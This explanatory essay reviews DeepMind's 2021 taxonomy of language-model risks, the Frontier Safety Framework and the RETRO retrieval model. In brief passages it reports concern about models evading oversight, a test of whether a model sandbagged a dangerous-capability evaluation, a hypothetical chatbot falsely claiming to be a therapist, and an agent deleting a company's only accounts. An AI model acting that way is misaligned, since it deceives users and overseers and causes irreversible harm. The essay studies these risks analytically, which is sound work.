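Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, noted that the taxonomy left out alignment risks and recommended another DeepMind paper, "Alignment of Language Agents", for them. The taxonomy cites that paper and shares several authors with it, so the omission was a division of labour, which DeepMind kept in 2022. In a note with the same title as the taxonomy paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the treatment of misuse and economic disruption fairly light. His criticism holds for weapons, which the paper does little more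 than mention in an entry about computer code. The 2022 version gave most of these risks even less space, because it only outlined anticipated risks.

Researchers closer to AI ethics have worked on a different limitation. The 2021 list excludes risks that depend on a specific application, but a model that is harmless for writing poems may be dangerous for giving medical advice. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, by Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, builds on existing taxonomies and proposes a structured way to assess and document the risks of a particular application.

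DeepMind later moved in a similar direction with "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023). The paper, by Weidinger and another team, proposed testing what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, on the grounds that context determines whether a capability causes harm.

### How the anticipated risks have turned out

Most of the evidence on cyber attacks concerns capability. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that code from language models needed human help to run smoothly, and expected it to need less in future. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes a leap in the automation, scale and sophistication of cyber attacks that use AI. This supports the forecast about capability, but the committee gives no specific attacks or victim numbers in the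 preface, so its description is much weaker evidence of harm.

The 2021 entry on overreliance describes an invented dialogue in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the system claims to be a qualified therapist. It adds that people respond socially to a chatbot that seems human even when they know it is a machine, so a notice telling them it is a machine may not protect them. Shah and Farquhar found that people checking facts could trust an AI system too much. That is evidence of overreliance on a system's accuracy, but it doesn't show that anyone has come to depend on a chatbot emotionally.

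The forecast about jobs is harder to check. The 2021 paper named customer service as work that language models might automate. It cited US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that the number of customer service workers in the country would fall by 2029, while demand for translators would grow rapidly despite better translation software. It described mass unemployment as unlikely in the short to medium term and presented a shift towards badly paid jobs as the greater concern. Even if the number of customer service jobs does fall by 2029, that alone won't show that language models were the cause, because employment also depends on the wider economy.

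### Systems that act on their own

The most important gap in the list is the risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using websites. In an appendix, Weidinger and colleagues define a "language agent" as a system that can only produce text, so in nearly all of their examples, harm depends on a person reading, believing or using what the model writes.

An agent can cause harm even when nobody believes a falsehood or means any harm. TC260 describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and warns that closer ties to the real world let security risks spread from computer networks into physical life. If a company asks an agent to free up storage and the agent deletes the only copy of the accounts, the accident fits none of the taxonomy's six areas.

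Later classifications have begun to fill this gap. Researchers at MIT used the 2022 taxonomy as a starting point for the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from many existing lists. Six of its seven domains closely match DeepMind's areas, and the seventh covers failures of AI systems themselves, including the pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. TC260's framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

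### From a list to thresholds

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, covers many of the severe risks that the 2021 paper excluded. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research by AI systems, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. In the latest version, 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Google leaves stereotypes, privacy and jobs to its other policies, so the framework complements the taxonomy rather than replacing it. Google also mentions "internal risk taxonomies" among its sources, but these may not come from the 2021 list.

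The framework goes further than the taxonomy by attaching consequences to what a model can do. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to outside users. Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked" levels. A model reaches one of these when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

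However, "acceptable" is a flexible standard. Google may consider that other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. A careless competitor could therefore make it easier for Google to release a dangerous model. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

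Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to the model and includes independent external testing. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, a possibility the 2021 list does not cover.

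## RETRO: a smaller model that looks up text

Larger language models predict text better because they do more computation on each token and memorise more of their training text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two effects in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Their model, RETRO, searches a database of text while it predicts, so its parameters don't have to hold every fact it might need. The largest version has 7.5 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and its database holds 1.75 trillion tokens from a multilingual version of MassiveText.

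### How the lookup works

One of the researchers' test texts is the Wikipedia article on the 2020 Summer Paralympics as it stood in September 2021, after they had collected their data. RETRO processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time, in 32 chunks of 64. The article's first chunk gives the dates on which the Games took place, 24 August to 5 September 2021. The second opens with the dates originally planned, which RETRO has to predict:

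1. BERT, an older Google language model, turns the first chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A search program finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors. The distance between a chunk C and a stored chunk N is ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖².
3. For each match, called a neighbour, the program fetches the 64 matching tokens and the 64 that follow them in the source, 128 in all.
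4. A small network encodes the neighbours, and the main model draws on them while it predicts the second chunk.

One of the neighbours was written before the pandemic delayed the Games and gives the original dates, 25 August to 6 September 2020. RETRO assigned those dates a much higher probability with retrieval than without it.

The fourth step uses chunked cross-attention. Suppose that h is the model's vector for a position in the second chunk, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the vectors of the retrieved tokens. The model computes a weighted average of the retrieved tokens and adds it to h:

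CA(h) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Vyⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(Qh · Kyⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Qh · Kyₖ)

Training sets the matrices Q, K and V, which determine which tokens count as relevant and what information the model takes from them. The largest RETRO attends to retrieved text at every third layer, starting with the ninth.

A chunk may use only neighbours found for earlier chunks, so the first chunk has none to use. Finding a chunk's own neighbours would require all of its tokens, including those the model has yet to predict. A passage chosen for its similarity to those tokens would reveal them, and when RETRO is writing, they don't exist yet. The researchers also excluded neighbours from the document being predicted, because their continuations could be the very text RETRO has to predict.

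In a smaller version of RETRO, the continuations alone gave 56% of the benefit of retrieval, while the matching chunks alone gave 22%. Working in chunks saves space. An earlier method, kNN-LM, stores a vector for every token and needs 15 terabytes for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens, while RETRO needs 215 gigabytes.

### Better prediction, but not better reasoning

The Pile is a benchmark of many kinds of text, scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. RETRO beat Jurassic-1 on 10 of the 16 subsets tested and Gopher on 9, although both models are more than twenty times its size. Its largest leads over Gopher were on out-of-copyright books (0.400 against 0.652) and computer code (0.199 against 0.367), which people often copy. On mathematics problems, RETRO did about as well as DeepMind's model of similar size without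 retrieval.

Developers can also add retrieval to an existing model. Borgeaud and colleagues froze a trained model's parameters and trained only the parts added for retrieval, using 3% as many sequences as pre-training had. The converted model performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch, and with retrieval off it performed exactly as it had before.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, a fine-tuned RETRO answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a model without retrieval. Another retrieval method, FiD, scored 51.4%. The researchers suspected that RETRO relied too little on the passages it received.

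Borgeaud and colleagues did not test RETRO on exams or reasoning, so their results don't show that it matches Gopher there. DeepMind released neither the code nor the model, so NVIDIA researchers rebuilt RETRO at sizes of up to 9.5 billion parameters. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), Wang, Ping and colleagues compared the rebuilt RETRO with a standard model of the same size and training. RETRO's average accuracy on nine tasks was only slightly higher, at 60.5% against 60.0%. On RACE, the reading test where size had helped Gopher most, RETRO scored lower, at 43.2% against 44.3%.

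### How much of the gain is copying

Even the prediction scores need care, because some of the test text was in RETRO's database. The clearest case is Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Researchers score models on it by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. DeepMind's baseline scored 22.96. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered perplexity to 18.97, and retrieval from all of MassiveText lowered it to 3.92.

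This fall is misleadingly large because RETRO could look up some of the test text, a problem known as test-set leakage. The researchers had removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, along with other documents that closely resembled test material, but many websites reproduce Wikipedia text in slightly different form. For the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe, the search returned almost all of the second and third chunks, which RETRO could then copy. Leakage can help any model that has memorised the text, but it helps RETRO more because RETRO can retrieve the text while making its predictions.

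To measure the effect of leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues found the ten nearest training passages for each 64-token test chunk and the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then rescored the models using only chunks whose longest shared run was below a chosen limit. RETRO still beat the baseline at the strictest limit, about eight tokens. They concluded that leakage explains only "a modest fraction" of the gains.

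Retrieval helped less on new text than on C4, a collection of web pages. On C4, RETRO with 425 million parameters scored 0.77 bits per byte, slightly better than a standard model with 7 billion (0.78). On 23 Wikipedia articles that were new or heavily edited in September 2021, RETRO needed about 1.5 billion parameters to come close to the same standard model (0.66 against 0.65). Retrieval therefore helped about as much as a sixteenfold increase in size on C4 but less than a fivefold increase on the new articles, although the two sets also differ in content.

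Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) looked at individual tokens in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter version and sorted test tokens by how long a run of text, ending at that token, also appeared in a neighbour. Retrieval made predictions slightly worse overall for tokens with no overlap. For tokens at the end of a five-token run, the prediction error was only 6% of the error for tokens without overlap. Allowing overlaps of eight tokens therefore still leaves the model plenty of text to copy. They attribute the gains "almost exclusively" to copying. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that the gain correlates more closely with shared words than with similarity of meaning.

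Norlund and colleagues used only about 2.5% as much data as DeepMind, and their method doesn't distinguish between kinds of copying. For example, RETRO's use of the original Paralympics dates counts as copying, though anyone who consults a reference work does the same. Their result is good evidence against DeepMind's suggestion that RETRO generalises by combining retrieved text with what its parameters store, but it doesn't show that looking up facts is useless.

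### The tenfold saving in compute

According to the Gopher paper, RETRO predicted text as well as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training compute. In a forum discussion of the release, commenters compared this result with a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He had written that he would be surprised if, a few years on, a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. If RETRO had already cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, progress might be more abrupt than he expected.

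Christiano replied that he wasn't surprised, because looking up relevant text obviously helps a model predict a web page. He expected a much smaller benefit in practical use, where people already put relevant information in the prompt. He also agreed with another commenter that much of the gain seemed to come from near-identical text in the database.

The comparison with GPT-3 also overstates the benefit of retrieval. In DeepMind's results, the 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval already beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 16 Pile subsets, so something else, such as different training data, must account for part of the reduction in size.

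In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models at five compute budgets and tested them on the MMLU exam with and without passages from their own training data. They estimated that a model without retrieval would need, on average, 4.9 times as much pre-training compute to reach the same score. The multiple fell to 2.9 at the largest budget, which was somewhat bigger than Gopher's. Removing passages that overlapped with the test questions made little difference. These figures, which leave out the compute used for retrieval itself, are much closer to Christiano's factor of four than to ten.

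A model can gain from looking up text it has already trained on. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that, for models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving such text gave 72–92% of the median gain from retrieving unseen documents. Pre-training evidently leaves models unable to use much of the information in a text, which supports RETRO's basic idea.

### The safety claims

DeepMind presented RETRO as a partial answer to several risks in its taxonomy. The first claimed benefit is lower energy use in training, which Borgeaud and colleagues infer from compute. This benefit depends on a small model replacing a large one. At equal size, a model with retrieval takes more compute, and Wang and colleagues needed about 25% more GPU hours to pre-train RETRO than a standard model. A developer therefore saves energy only on tasks where looking up text can replace parameters, such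 as recalling facts.

The second claim is that RETRO's output is easier to trace to its sources. Rae and colleagues write in the blog post that comparing the output with the retrieved passages lets researchers "interpret why the model makes certain predictions". The passages show what text RETRO had available, but its parameters also shape every prediction. To find out whether the passages affected a prediction, researchers have to remove or change them and run the model again.

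Borgeaud and colleagues did this by turning retrieval off. One of their examples shows how limited the explanation can be. In an article about the novel *Great Circle*, retrieval greatly increased the probability RETRO gave to "Publishers Weekly", the name of a magazine that had reviewed the book, as the next words. But the retrieved passages were about the magazine's reviews of other books. They explain why RETRO predicted the name but aren't evidence that the magazine reviewed *Great Circle*.

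*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for models without retrieval that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for exact matches with a model's answer. The search runs after the model has answered and takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did poorly on copied code with renamed variables when the excerpt was longer than 15 tokens.

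Many newer systems cite their sources themselves, but the model may not have used the sources it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement and faithful if the model used the source. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it five passages and a question, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three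 Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set based on web pages. The altered passage contained part of the answer, so the test measures how easily matching words attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. RETRO's record of retrieved passages is more reliable than a citation the model writes, because the search program produces the record.

Borgeaud and colleagues also argue that developers can delete harmful or private text from the database, or add new facts, without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When their RETRO retrieved from its pre-training text, the measured probability of toxic output was 40%, compared with 37% for the standard model. When they switched the database to Wikipedia, it fell to 35%. But RETRO also trains on much of the text in its database, so deleting a document doesn't remove what the parameters have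 memorised. Borgeaud and colleagues only propose a fix, a form of training that limits what a model can retain about any one person. Adding a document also leaves outdated ones in the database, as the old Paralympics dates show.

Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can search its training data can copy private information directly, which makes the privacy risk worse until someone finds and deletes the text. They also say that retrieval can amplify bias in the data, and that the choice of passages can add more. The rise in toxicity that Wang and colleagues measured is an example of amplified bias, since the retrieved passages were more toxic on average than the text RETRO wrote.

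### Why retrieved text moved into the prompt

Wang and colleagues also improved RETRO with a simple change, putting the most relevant passage directly into the main model's input and leaving the others to cross-attention. This raised their version's score on Natural Questions from 40.9% to 54.1%. Before the change, their version had scored lower than DeepMind's, probably because it had trained on less text. A standard model fine-tuned with passages in its prompt reached 50.9%, so pre-training with retrieval still helped, but less than putting the best passage in the prompt.

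In 2023, Wang and colleagues added a retrieved passage to the start of a standard model's prompt without fine-tuning the model, and average accuracy on their nine tasks fell to about 24.5%. Newer models use retrieved passages much better. Fang and colleagues gave passages to an off-the-shelf Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its MMLU score rose from 71.6% to 77.7%.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) added retrieved text to the model's prompt, using an open database of 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly as large as RETRO's. On factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with retrieval beat the 13-billion-parameter version without it. On MMLU, retrieval helped models of every size but did not make a smaller model outperform a larger one, perhaps because the exam requires more reasoning.

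Shao and colleagues describe adding retrieved text to the prompt as the dominant approach to retrieval. It is simple and works with existing search tools and language models, even when a developer can reach the model only through a company's interface. RETRO needs extra layers and training. It also searches with fixed chunks of 64 tokens, so a developer has to pad a shorter question before RETRO can search with it. Liu and colleagues list Bing Chat, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the systems that retrieve documents before they answer.
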